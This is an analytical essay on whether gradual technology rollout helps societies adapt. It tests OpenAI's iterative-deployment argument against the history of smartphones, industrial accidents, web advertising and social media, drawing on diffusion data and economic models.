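# Does Gradual Technology Rollout Produce Societal Adaptation?

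## The claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt

Gradual release means introducing a technology in steps instead of all at once. A developer can improve a product a little at a time or let a few people use it before everyone else, or the product may spread slowly through the population. AI companies and many researchers argue that gradual release is safer than sudden release because people and institutions need time to notice what a technology does, change their habits and write rules for it. Companies also use this argument to explain why they release powerful AI systems while much about those systems remains unknown. Smartphones, social media, online advertising and the automation of work offer some evidence on whether the argument is right, because they all spread over years or decades and societies had that long to respond to the harms.

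The best-known version of the claim comes from OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said it would deploy successively more powerful AI systems and gain experience with each, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It also lets people work out together what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

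OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. The developer releases a series of improving systems and learns from the use of each. A later OpenAI statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains that the company used to picture AGI as a single jump. On that view, it made sense to treat current systems with more caution than their apparent power warranted, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

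The case for gradual release combines two claims. The first is that the developer sees how people use and misuse one system and corrects the next. *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", on the grounds that most expert predictions in the field have been wrong so far. The second claim is that society adjusts. The first is fairly easy to believe, since one organisation holds the usage records, employs the engineers and has a commercial reason to fix what fails. No single organisation is responsible for society's adjustment in the same way. A company could learn a great deal from every release while schools, courts and legislatures learned very little, and only the second claim bears on whether gradual release produces societal adaptation.

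OpenAI attaches conditions to that claim, including that the harms along the way stay bearable. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Politico in an interview reposted in part in Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, though not catastrophic risks. *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned that a transition that starts slowly may still be fast in its final stages, and that the world may have to slow down to give society enough time to adapt, even if no technical safety problem requires it.

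OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicts that if AI turns out to be a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, people will have a chance to adapt and the usual tools of public policy should work. If superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, OpenAI doubts that society can adapt in the "normal way" or that typical regulation would do much. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, names speed as the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, since resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades. The historical record therefore bears on AI only to the extent that AI behaves like those older technologies, and OpenAI itself is unsure how far it will.

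The newest statements rely less on time alone. Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still held that society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability" and that the joint evolution of society and technology "requires time". Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wanted an international organisation that could slow the development of the most capable models when necessary, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the proposal would require a laboratory to show sufficient safeguards before it passed each capability threshold.

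Under iterative deployment, the time between releases is itself supposed to help society adapt, whereas the November proposal would delay the next step until someone had shown that a required condition was met. But the first threshold would be a technical test of whether people can still monitor what the models do. The reported terms do not require a laboratory to wait for schools or labour markets to adapt, and Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

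### Three meanings of "gradual"

People who defend gradual release mean different things by it. Sometimes they mean small steps in capability, so that each new system is only somewhat better than the last. OpenAI counts it as a safety advantage that the world has met "incrementally better capabilities" over the years. Sometimes they mean staged access, in which a developer lets a limited group use a system, or releases a weaker version, before general release. OpenAI says in the same document that it might restrict riskier models to trusted users or restricted environments. And sometimes they mean slow diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, which usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

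A release can be gradual in capability without being gradual in diffusion. OpenAI wants small capability steps, but it also wants fast diffusion. In 2025 it said that AI at roughly the level of that time "should diffuse everywhere" with minimal extra regulation, and Altman and Pachocki list a personal AGI for everyone on Earth among the company's goals. A model can be a modest improvement on its predecessor and still reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks. For a headteacher deciding what to do about homework, the number of pupils who use the model probably matters more than how far it improves on last year's version. OpenAI also said in 2025 that the gap between what AI could do and what most people did with it was "immense", so the practical effects of a large capability step may still arrive slowly.

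Smartphones and online advertising are mainly cases of slow diffusion, accompanied by steady small improvements. Workplace automation is the purest case of slow diffusion, because firms replace equipment over decades. Social media is a mixture. Facebook opened to students at one American college after another from 2004 and to the general public only in 2006, which was a form of staged access even if that was not the purpose. The AI systems released since 2019 have spread quickly, combining small capability steps with staged access for some models. Giving security teams a model that finds software flaws before attackers can use it is almost entirely staged access.

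In the older cases, nobody spread out the rollout to give society time to adapt. Phone makers sold to whoever would pay, Facebook's early limits suited a small company trying to grow, and factories bought machines once they became cheaper than the alternative. These cases can therefore show whether slowness alone helps, but not what happens when a developer sets the pace deliberately, watches for harm during each interval and is willing to stop. Deliberate pacing might do better because somebody is using the time. It might also do worse. OpenAI itself lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment, and critics of the policy make that argument much more forcefully.

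### What counts as adaptation

Testing the claim requires a definition of adaptation that does not already assume gradual release. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected harm from AI, while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. They take this distinction from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions, the source of the problem, from limiting the damage caused by the warming that happens anyway.

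Their framework divides the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim. A company develops a general-purpose model, which becomes available to many people, including a criminal. The criminal uses it to automatically write convincing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when one of the messages works and the criminal gets into the firm's files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

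Society can adapt at each of the last three links. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. Firms can keep the names and contact details of their staff out of easy reach, and the law can make punishment a credible threat. Defence is meant to make the messages fail once they are sent. Firms can train their staff to recognise phishing, install tools that flag suspicious mail, and let very few employees open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm after a successful break-in. The firm might already have planted false documents among the real ones, and the government might discourage employees with unwritten know-how from going to work for the buyer.

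Staged release falls outside all three kinds of adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues class it as an intervention on diffusion because it changes who has the system but leaves the rest of society as it was. They still recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. Under this distinction, OpenAI's claim can be stated as the causal hypothesis that slower release produces adaptation.

Adaptation should be measured by harm at a given level of diffusion, because total harm can mislead in both directions. If a technology's users quadruple while the damage per user halves, total damage doubles even though society has adapted. In a technology's early years, total harm may be low only because few people own it, and an observer could mistake that for adaptation.

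Bernardi and colleagues write that some adaptation arises spontaneously, but that it usually benefits from planning and effort. In their example, pedestrian deaths fell partly because pedestrians became more careful and partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki also use the example of cars, crediting seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash testing and better roads with making the car broadly beneficial. People had to design and pay for each of these measures, and several required legislation.

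### How fast technologies spread

Whether slow diffusion gives society enough time to adapt depends on how slow it is. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) has the best American data on smartphone adoption over time, drawn from repeated surveys of adults. Facebook announced its own milestones. For ChatGPT, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records the figures that Altman gave on stage, CTV News reported a later one, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the most recent.

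| Technology and measure | Date | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smartphones, share of US adults owning one | May 2011 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| | July 2015 | 68% | Pew Research Center |
| | February 2019 | 81% | Pew Research Center |
| | June 2026 | 91% | Pew Research Center |
| Facebook, monthly users worldwide | August 2008 | 100 million | Facebook |
| | October 2012 | 1 billion | Facebook |
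| ChatGPT, weekly users worldwide | 2023 | 100 million | Willison |
| | October 2025 | over 800 million | Willison |
| | February 2026 | 900 million | CTV News |
| OpenAI's services together, weekly users | September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |

The rows measure slightly different things. Owning a phone is a bigger commitment than opening a website once a month, a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, and OpenAI's latest figure is for its "collective" users, which may include people who never open ChatGPT. The broad picture is the same despite these differences. Smartphone ownership rose 33 percentage points in the four years after 2011 but only ten in the seven years after February 2019, which is the usual levelling off. Facebook took a little over four years to grow from 100 million monthly users to a billion, while OpenAI took about three to grow from 100 million weekly users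 to more than a billion.

Even smartphones spread quickly compared with the pace of lawmaking. If a rule begun in 2011 had taken eight years to write, about four in five American adults would already have had a smartphone when it took effect. ChatGPT would have grown at least tenfold during the three years a legislature took to regulate it, starting in 2023.

### Why the claim is hard to test

If a technology spreads over twenty years and society has better rules for it by the end, the slow spread may have made those rules possible. But the rules might have taken just as long if everyone had bought the technology in the first year, in which case the slow spread contributed nothing. A separate event, such as a disaster or a lawsuit, may also have produced the rules and would have forced a response at any speed. The history of one technology in one country cannot distinguish between these explanations,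 however closely the adaptation follows the spread. Testing the claim requires a comparison with what would have happened if the same technology, with the same potential for harm, had been released faster.

Adaptation can also cause a slow rollout, as when regulators and wary customers resist a technology and so slow its spread. A slow rollout could also delay adaptation. A harm that grows by a few cases a year is easy to overlook or get used to, while the same harm arriving all at once might draw wide news coverage and lead to a law within months.

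The claim that slowness helps is also ambiguous, because slow spread can reduce harm without helping society adapt. Suppose a legislature needs ten years to deal with a harm, however fast the technology spreads. If it spreads slowly, a third of the population is using it when the law passes; if it spreads fast, nearly everyone has been using it for years. Slow spread spares many people the harm, which is a real benefit, but it does nothing to produce or improve the law. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that people will use the extra time to understand the technology and respond to it better.

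Two kinds of comparison come closer to the missing counterfactual. The first uses staggered rollouts, in which a technology reaches different places at different dates, often for reasons that have little to do with how well each place could cope. Researchers can compare early and late places at the point when the technology is equally widespread in each. If the late places, which had years to watch the early ones, suffer less harm, the extra time probably helped. If they suffer as much, it probably did not, at least for the kinds of adaptation that a town, a college or a family can carry out alone. This method cannot detect the effect of national laws or fixes built into the product, since these reach early and late places at the same time.

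The other comparison is between technologies that spread slowly and ones that arrived suddenly, based on how long each society took to respond after the harm became known. If societies responded to sudden arrivals as fast or faster, slow spread does not drive the response. This comparison can capture national law, which the staggered rollout cannot. It is less reliable, though, because the technologies differ in much besides speed, there are few of them, and people tend to remember the sudden cases that provoked a response.

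## How extra time turns into adaptation, and where the process breaks

The extra years a slow rollout gives a society reduce harm only if people use them to complete several steps, roughly in order. People have to notice the harm and trace it to the technology. The news then has to reach a person or organisation with the power and a reason to respond. They have to choose a response, and somebody has to enforce it. If one of these steps fails, the later ones do not happen, however many years are left.

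### What stops each step

The early steps often fail without anyone knowing. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, describes three stages that come before a court case, called naming, blaming and claiming. People have to perceive that something has injured them, then hold someone responsible, then ask for a remedy, and the process can stop at any stage. When a computer program rejects a job application, for example, the applicant may never learn that a program was involved. She may learn it but blame her own CV, or she may blame the employer but not know where to complain. In all three cases, the people who write the rules don't find out about the problem from her.

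Tracing a harm to a technology is harder across a whole population. Slow spread gives researchers more years to collect data, but a harm that builds up over fifteen years coincides with changes in the economy, in schools and in much else, so its cause is harder to isolate than if it had appeared within a year. Extra time also does little good if the leading experts are wrong. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes how, in the 1930s, the findings of the leading scientific authority came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead.

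Even when the evidence is good, the people with power may have little reason to act on it. Andrew Askland made this point in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), writing that legislators often care most about re-election and that regulators often pursue their own interests instead of the purposes of their rules. A company may profit from a product while other people bear the damage. Time alone does not change these motives, and it can make matters worse, because an industry that grows for ten years before anyone proposes a rule can spend the profits from those years opposing it.

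A willing legislature can still stall if its members agree that a law is out of date but disagree about what should replace it. Once they pass a new law, an agency needs staff and money to enforce it, and the product may have changed since the law was drafted.

### Half a century of lag in one country

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term cultural lag for the delay between a technical change and society's adjustment to it. He separated the material things people use, such as machines and factories, from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to them. He hypothesized that the material side usually changes first and the adjustment follows, sometimes many years later. He thought that with enough prediction and planning, a society could in principle adjust at the same time as the technology changed.

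Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents in the United States. Industry grew gradually there, since his figures for coal, iron, railways and industrial employment rise over decades without a sharp break. A worker injured by a machine had to sue his employer, who could argue that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, that his own carelessness had contributed, or that another employee was at fault. Workmen's compensation laws replaced most of these lawsuits with nearly automatic payments. Ogburn judged that the country needed such laws by sometime between 1850 and 1870 but didn't get them until around 1915. He calculated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, assuming the accident rates of the 1910s also held earlier.

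A death at a machine is easy to notice and to trace to the machine. The remedy, workers' compensation, was also known, because Germany had adopted it in 1884. The process broke down when states tried to put it into law. Ogburn pointed out that industrial workers suffered the injuries, while representatives of the whole population had to pass the law and other groups expected to pay for it. Courts then struck down early compensation laws in Maryland and Montana, and New York's general act of 1910. Once states began to succeed, the laws spread quickly. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but 22 had one by 1915 and 42 of the 48 by the end of 1921. Many of these laws were optional for employers, and most covered at best perhaps three-quarters of employees.

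American legislators had at least forty years of warning as industry gradually grew, but for most of that time they made only piecemeal changes to liability law. This suggests that when legislators lack a reason to act, several decades may not give them one, though it does not prove that faster industrialisation would have brought compensation sooner.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records that later sociologists criticized Ogburn's concept of lag as subjective, and that it stayed popular partly because it let scholars take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something objective. In the accident case, anyone can look up when a law came into force, but the starting date of the lag depends on a judgement about when the country *should* have had one. Regulatory lag is a narrower measure that runs from the first good evidence of a harm to a rule that is in force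 and enforced. People can still disagree about what counts as good evidence, but they don't have to agree on the right policy before they can measure the lag.

### Knowledge and lock-in both grow with use

In the accident case people knew about the harm long before they acted, but with newer technologies they may learn of it too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know so little early on because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and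 economic life.

Acting early on thin evidence also has a downside. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

Collingridge's own answer, as Genus and Stirling describe it, was that societies should prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He called the cost of remedying a wrong decision its control cost. Nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle all had high control costs because they needed long lead times, large units, a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. Control cost has little to do with speed. A nuclear programme spreads slowly but is very hard to undo, while a company can push a faulty software feature to a billion phones in a week and withdraw it the week after.

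The economist W. Brian Arthur gave one of the standard explanations of why technologies become so costly to control. He described lock-in, the state in which so many people and firms depend on a technology that changing it has become very expensive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies that compete for buyers, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, and they arrive in random order. If one technology gets far enough ahead by chance, every later buyer chooses it, including those who would naturally prefer its rival.

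Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer values technology B at 10 units more than technology A, and that each earlier user adds 0.01 units to a technology's value. The buyer switches to A once A leads by more than 1,000 users. When A leads by 10,000, a subsidy for B would have to be worth more than 90 units to win the buyer back. This mechanism led Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, to conclude that standard taxes or subsidies do not easily change the outcome, and that the winning technology may not be the best one.

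In this model, lock-in depends on how many people have adopted a technology, not on how many years have passed, so slower adoption postpones it. But Arthur left time out of the model to keep it simple, and in practice it may matter too, because contracts, training and habits can accumulate among a fairly small group of users. His own example, the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, took hold gradually as employers bought machines with that layout, typists learned it, teachers taught it, and nearly all rival manufacturers eventually copied it.

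Arthur was also writing about competition between products, so his argument applies less directly to laws. It applies most directly when the remedy is an alternative design or business model, because users and firms then have to give up something they already depend on.

### Lawmaking has its own pace

Gary Marchant, a law professor, and his co-editors call the widening gap between technology and law the pacing problem. Marchant divided it into two parts, one of which is that legislators tend to write rules for the world as it stands. In 1990 the US Congress set out progressively harsher duties for states whose air contained too much ozone, and tied them to the ozone limit then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and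 redrafting followed.

The institutions themselves have also slowed down. US agencies have to produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule that will survive in court. Legislatures deal with only a few of the issues before them and may not return to a subject for decades. Courts are slow by design. In 2001, when an appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged abuse of its market power, the conduct was six years old, and the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

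Marchant and colleagues are more convincing about particular legal delays than about technology accelerating in general. Much of their evidence for acceleration is counts of journals, patents, transistors and DNA sequences, which measure technical activity but give little indication of how many new rules a society needs. They also acknowledge that scholars disagree about how much rulemaking has slowed and why.

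Gradual release would not remove the causes of these legal delays, since court review, analytical requirements and political deadlock would hold up rules about slow technologies as well as fast ones. Releasing a technology in small capability steps may even make the drafting harder. A legislature that takes four years to regulate a product that changes every six months will pass a law about a version nobody uses any more, unless it words the law generally enough to cover later versions. Marchant thought it highly unlikely that anyone would slow down economically valuable technologies, and focused on making the law more adaptable.

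### The economic argument for starting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, offer a formal argument for adopting a new technology slowly at first. They model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but the longer the economy goes without one, the less likely it seems. If one does come, some sectors that have already switched cannot go back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

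A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds

μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck. In the example that Acemoglu and Lensman work through, these start at 20% for μ, 5% a year for λ and 50% for η. Multiplied together they come to 0.5%, so a sector should wait until the yearly gain from switching is larger than half a per cent of L. After twenty years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8% and the hurdle with it. The sectors with the least potential for damage should switch first and the most dangerous ones last. With damages of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the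 old one.

If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Surprisingly, a faster-improving technology should therefore spread more slowly, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At their rate of 4% a year, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times that amount. The result reverses when the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output.

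Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. They reason that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread use. Collingridge believed the opposite about new technologies. Gans found that when regulators learn from actual adoption, this generally favours faster adoption because harms are revealed sooner, and that the case is stronger when adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn something from early use, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

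I find one other feature of the model important for the question of adaptation.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone recognises the disaster when it comes, and every sector that can return to the old technology does so at once. Nobody has to trace the harm to its source, win over a legislature or enforce anything. The model gives a good reason to limit irreversible commitments while the danger is unclear, but it cannot show that society would use the delay to prepare. The case for slowing adoption also differs between sectors. Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too fast, sometimes in the most harmful sectors first. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman propose is to keep the technology out of those sectors until the risk has fallen. They add that faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse.

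### A worked illustration

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on these assumptions. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate for any real technology. Suppose that 1% of the population uses a technology when people first notice a harm, and that adoption then follows the usual slow-fast-slow curve:

A(t) = 1/(1 + 99e^(−gt))

Here A is the share of the population using the technology, t is the number of years since people noticed the harm, and g sets the speed. g is 0.8 per year for the fast technology and 0.4 per year for the slow one.

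| | Fast (g = 0.8) | Slow (g = 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption when a five-year response arrives | 36% | 7% |
| Years from 1% to 50% adoption | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Years from 10% to 50% adoption | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Largest rise in a single year, in percentage points | about 20 | about 10 |

If the response takes five years whether the rollout is fast or slow, a slow rollout reduces harm but doesn't help anyone adapt. In those five years, 100 people accumulate about 54 person-years of use under the fast rollout and 15 under the slow one.

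Lock-in changes this. Suppose a response works only if it arrives before half the population depends on the technology. A five-year response then succeeds in both cases, though with only about nine months to spare in the fast one. An eight-year response succeeds only in the slow case. If, as Collingridge feared, people notice the harm only after adoption has reached 10%, even a five-year response arrives more than two years too late for the fast technology, but just in time for the slow one. Under these assumptions, slow diffusion makes adaptation possible.

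The advantage disappears if slow spread also slows the response. In this formula, adoption when the response arrives depends only on speed multiplied by delay. If halving the speed doubles the delay from five years to ten, the response arrives at 36% adoption in both cases, but by then people have used the slow technology for twice as many person-years. Measured by total use, the slow case is worse if its response takes more than about eight years.

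Gradual change might delay a response because nobody pays attention to it. We can test this against the history of disasters and reforms. Suppose legislators respond only after adoption has risen by 15 percentage points within a year. The fast technology meets that condition after nearly five years, when about a third of the population uses it. The slow technology never does, because its largest yearly rise is about 10 points, so it spreads to everyone without any response.

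Even then, fast spread helps only a little. Five years after legislators notice the fast technology, about 96% of the population is using it. If lock-in sets in at 50%, they would have only about ten months to complete their response. Sudden spread prompts a response in this example, but the response works only if it is very quick or if the technology is still easy to change when nearly everyone has it.

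A slow rollout helps when people can see the harm while users are still few, when the response takes about as long however fast the technology spreads, and when dependence grows with the number of users. It hurts when it delays the response by more than it delays the spread. If nobody with the power to act ever has a reason to, a slow rollout only delays the technology's spread to the whole population by some years.

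## What users learn without any new rule

Some adaptation happens without legislatures or regulators. People use a product, notice its drawbacks and change what they do. If gradual release helps anywhere, it should help here, because people get years of practice with a technology before it becomes widespread. Web advertising is the best example.

### Learning not to see advertisements

In October 1994 the website HotWired ran one of the first banner advertisements, for the telephone company AT&T. Digiday, citing O'Connell, the founder of the agency behind the ad, gives its initial click rate as 44%. Frank D'Angelo, an advertising executive who also worked on the launch campaign, claimed 78% (CBS News, 2009). Nobody can check either number, because the agency's staff counted hits by going through server logs with a highlighter. For later years, the history site thefirstwebsite gives typical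 click rates of a few per cent in the late 1990s, 0.1% to 0.5% in the 2000s and well under 0.1% today. These figures are rough, but a fall from tens of per cent to under 0.1% is far too large to be a counting error.

The fall does not prove that people learned anything, because the novelty also wore off and the number of banners grew rapidly. Benway and Lane's 1998 experiments are better evidence. Participants looked for specific information on web pages, some of which was in large, colourful banners. According to Usability News, they often failed to find it there. In *Banner blindness*, Benway reported that people missed banners more often when they were high on the page, away from the other links. *Text Advertising Blindness* later found that position also mattered for plain text advertisements, which people missed more often on the right of the page than at the top. Users seem to have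 learned where advertisements usually are and to skip those places. They can therefore miss information they want, as Benway's participants did. They still notice some banners, however. In a 1999 study cited by Usability News, 40% of people recalled a banner immediately afterwards, about the same as for a television commercial.

Many users have installed ad blockers. *One stat the ad industry should be freaking out about* (Huddleston, 2015) reported nearly 200 million active users worldwide. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) puts the number above one billion, or 30% of everyone online. eyeo is an ad-blocking company and the two counts may use different methods, so the exact growth is uncertain. Advertising platforms have tried to defeat the blockers, and EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking* describes users responding by moving to browsers that block ads by default. One of these browsers,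 Brave, passed 100 million monthly users in October 2025.

Banners suit this kind of learning unusually well. A person who looks at one sees within a second or two that it is irrelevant to what she came for. The attention she wastes is her own, and she can stop looking whatever anyone else does. So learning by use plausibly needs quick and visible feedback, a loss that falls on the person who can change, and a change that works even if nobody else makes it. If so, people should learn poorly when any of these is missing, even over many years.

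Conversely, people should learn quickly when all of them are present. Benway and Lane published their study only four years after the first banner. Learning probably depended on how many banners a person had seen, and a heavy user could see a great many in a few months. A slower rollout of web advertising would have spared some people the banners for longer, but there is little reason to think it would have made anyone better at ignoring them.

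### When the advertisement looks like an article

Native advertising is paid content that looks like the publisher's own articles. By the late 2010s, nearly all major American news sites earned money from it, according to Boston University's *In the Fake News Era, Native Ads Are Muddying the Waters*. A reader who mistakes one of these ads for news gets no feedback, because nothing happens afterward to show her that she was wrong.

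Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) showed a representative sample of 800 American adults an article with a label disclosing that it was advertising. They varied the label's wording and prominence, and whether it included the sponsor's logo. Overall, fewer than one reader in ten recognised the article as an advertisement. Recognition rose from 3.4% with the least prominent label to 12.0% with the most prominent, and explicit wording raised it from 5.5% to 11.0%. Recognition was also higher with the logo than without it (10.5% against 6.6%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

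These readers had lived with web advertising for more than twenty years, but most of what they had learned depended on the look and position of banners, so it did not transfer when the format changed. Low recognition is not limited to one experiment. Amazeen wrote in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* that typically fewer than one in four people can identify a native advertisement on a news site.

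Amazeen and Muddiman found in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?* that warning readers about native advertising beforehand made them more likely to recognise it. They also found that readers thought less of publishers who carried it. Publishers are best placed to give readers the feedback they lack, but a publisher who expects this reaction has a reason not to make the label too obvious.

### Knowing about a habit and keeping it

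Social media users get some feedback. They know roughly how long they spend on their phones, and many of them think it is too long. But the harm, such as a bad night's sleep, comes later than the pleasure. Users also can't see what their lives would be like without the app.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, gave people that comparison. They recruited Facebook users through advertisements on the site and randomly assigned some to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. An index of subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. A later five-week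 deactivation of Facebook or Instagram had a smaller effect, about 0.05 standard deviations.

After the experiment ended, the people who had left Facebook for four weeks used it much less than the control group and put a lower money value on it. They may have learned something during the break that they had not learned in years of use, or the break may have weakened a habit. Either way, ordinary use had not brought them to the level of use they chose after the break.

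In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to separate habit from lack of self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less, as one would expect if use is partly habit.

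Participants understood this quite well and correctly predicted that the bonus would keep affecting their use after it ended. But they barely acted on that knowledge. They knew about the bonus three weeks in advance, and cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier, but their early reduction was 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take habit fully into account. People in the control group also underestimated their future use in every survey, by about 6 minutes a day on average, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

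Another group could set daily time limits that in most cases they could not immediately override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and on average they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Phones already come with similar free tools. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that people rarely use these tools, partly because they sit deep in settings menus, and that most let the user override a limit at once. The experiment's surveys had walked people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that the tool would have reduced use less without this help. Many people therefore wanted to use their phones less and already had a rough version of the tool, but experience had not led them to use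 it.

Allcott and colleagues use a model to estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on a self-selected sample during the first months of the pandemic. This excess use also varied widely, from under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than a hundred for 13%.

### What users would pay for everyone to leave

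Even a person with perfect self-control may be unable to fix the problem alone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students what it would take for them to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Students chose between keeping the app and various sums of money, knowing that the researchers might carry out one of their choices. They first considered leaving alone, then leaving when all other participating students at their university had also received an offer to leave, and finally having the accounts of all participating students, including their own, deactivated at once.

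| Situation | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving when the others also have an offer | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Users switch from needing money to offering it because being left out makes them worse off. In Bursztyn and colleagues' framework, the payment a user needs to leave alone equals the value she gets from the platform existing, minus the value of being a non-user while others stay. For TikTok, the averages above give 55 = −24 − (−79). Being the only person without TikTok would leave the average user about $79 worse off over four weeks, so she stays, even though she dislikes that outcome too.

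Users who wished the platform didn't exist most often mentioned fear of missing out when asked why they stayed. Only 5% preferred a world without map apps, which the researchers used as a comparison, so it is unlikely that students were just expressing a general dislike of technology companies or phones.

The results are less solid for Instagram than for TikTok. The median Instagram user would still have needed about $10 to accept a deactivation for everyone, so the negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone at their university to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. About half the eligible users declined to take part, and they probably liked the apps more than those who took part. The collective deactivation never happened, because it required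 two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that the first people to join a platform are usually those who really like it, since few others are there yet to make them feel left out. Reluctant users join later, when staying away would mean missing out. A society watching the first years of a slow rollout would therefore see mostly satisfied users, and would learn about the trap only once the platform was large. Extending those early years would only produce more of the same misleading evidence.

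Alternatives are also worth less to a person who quits a platform alone. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left.

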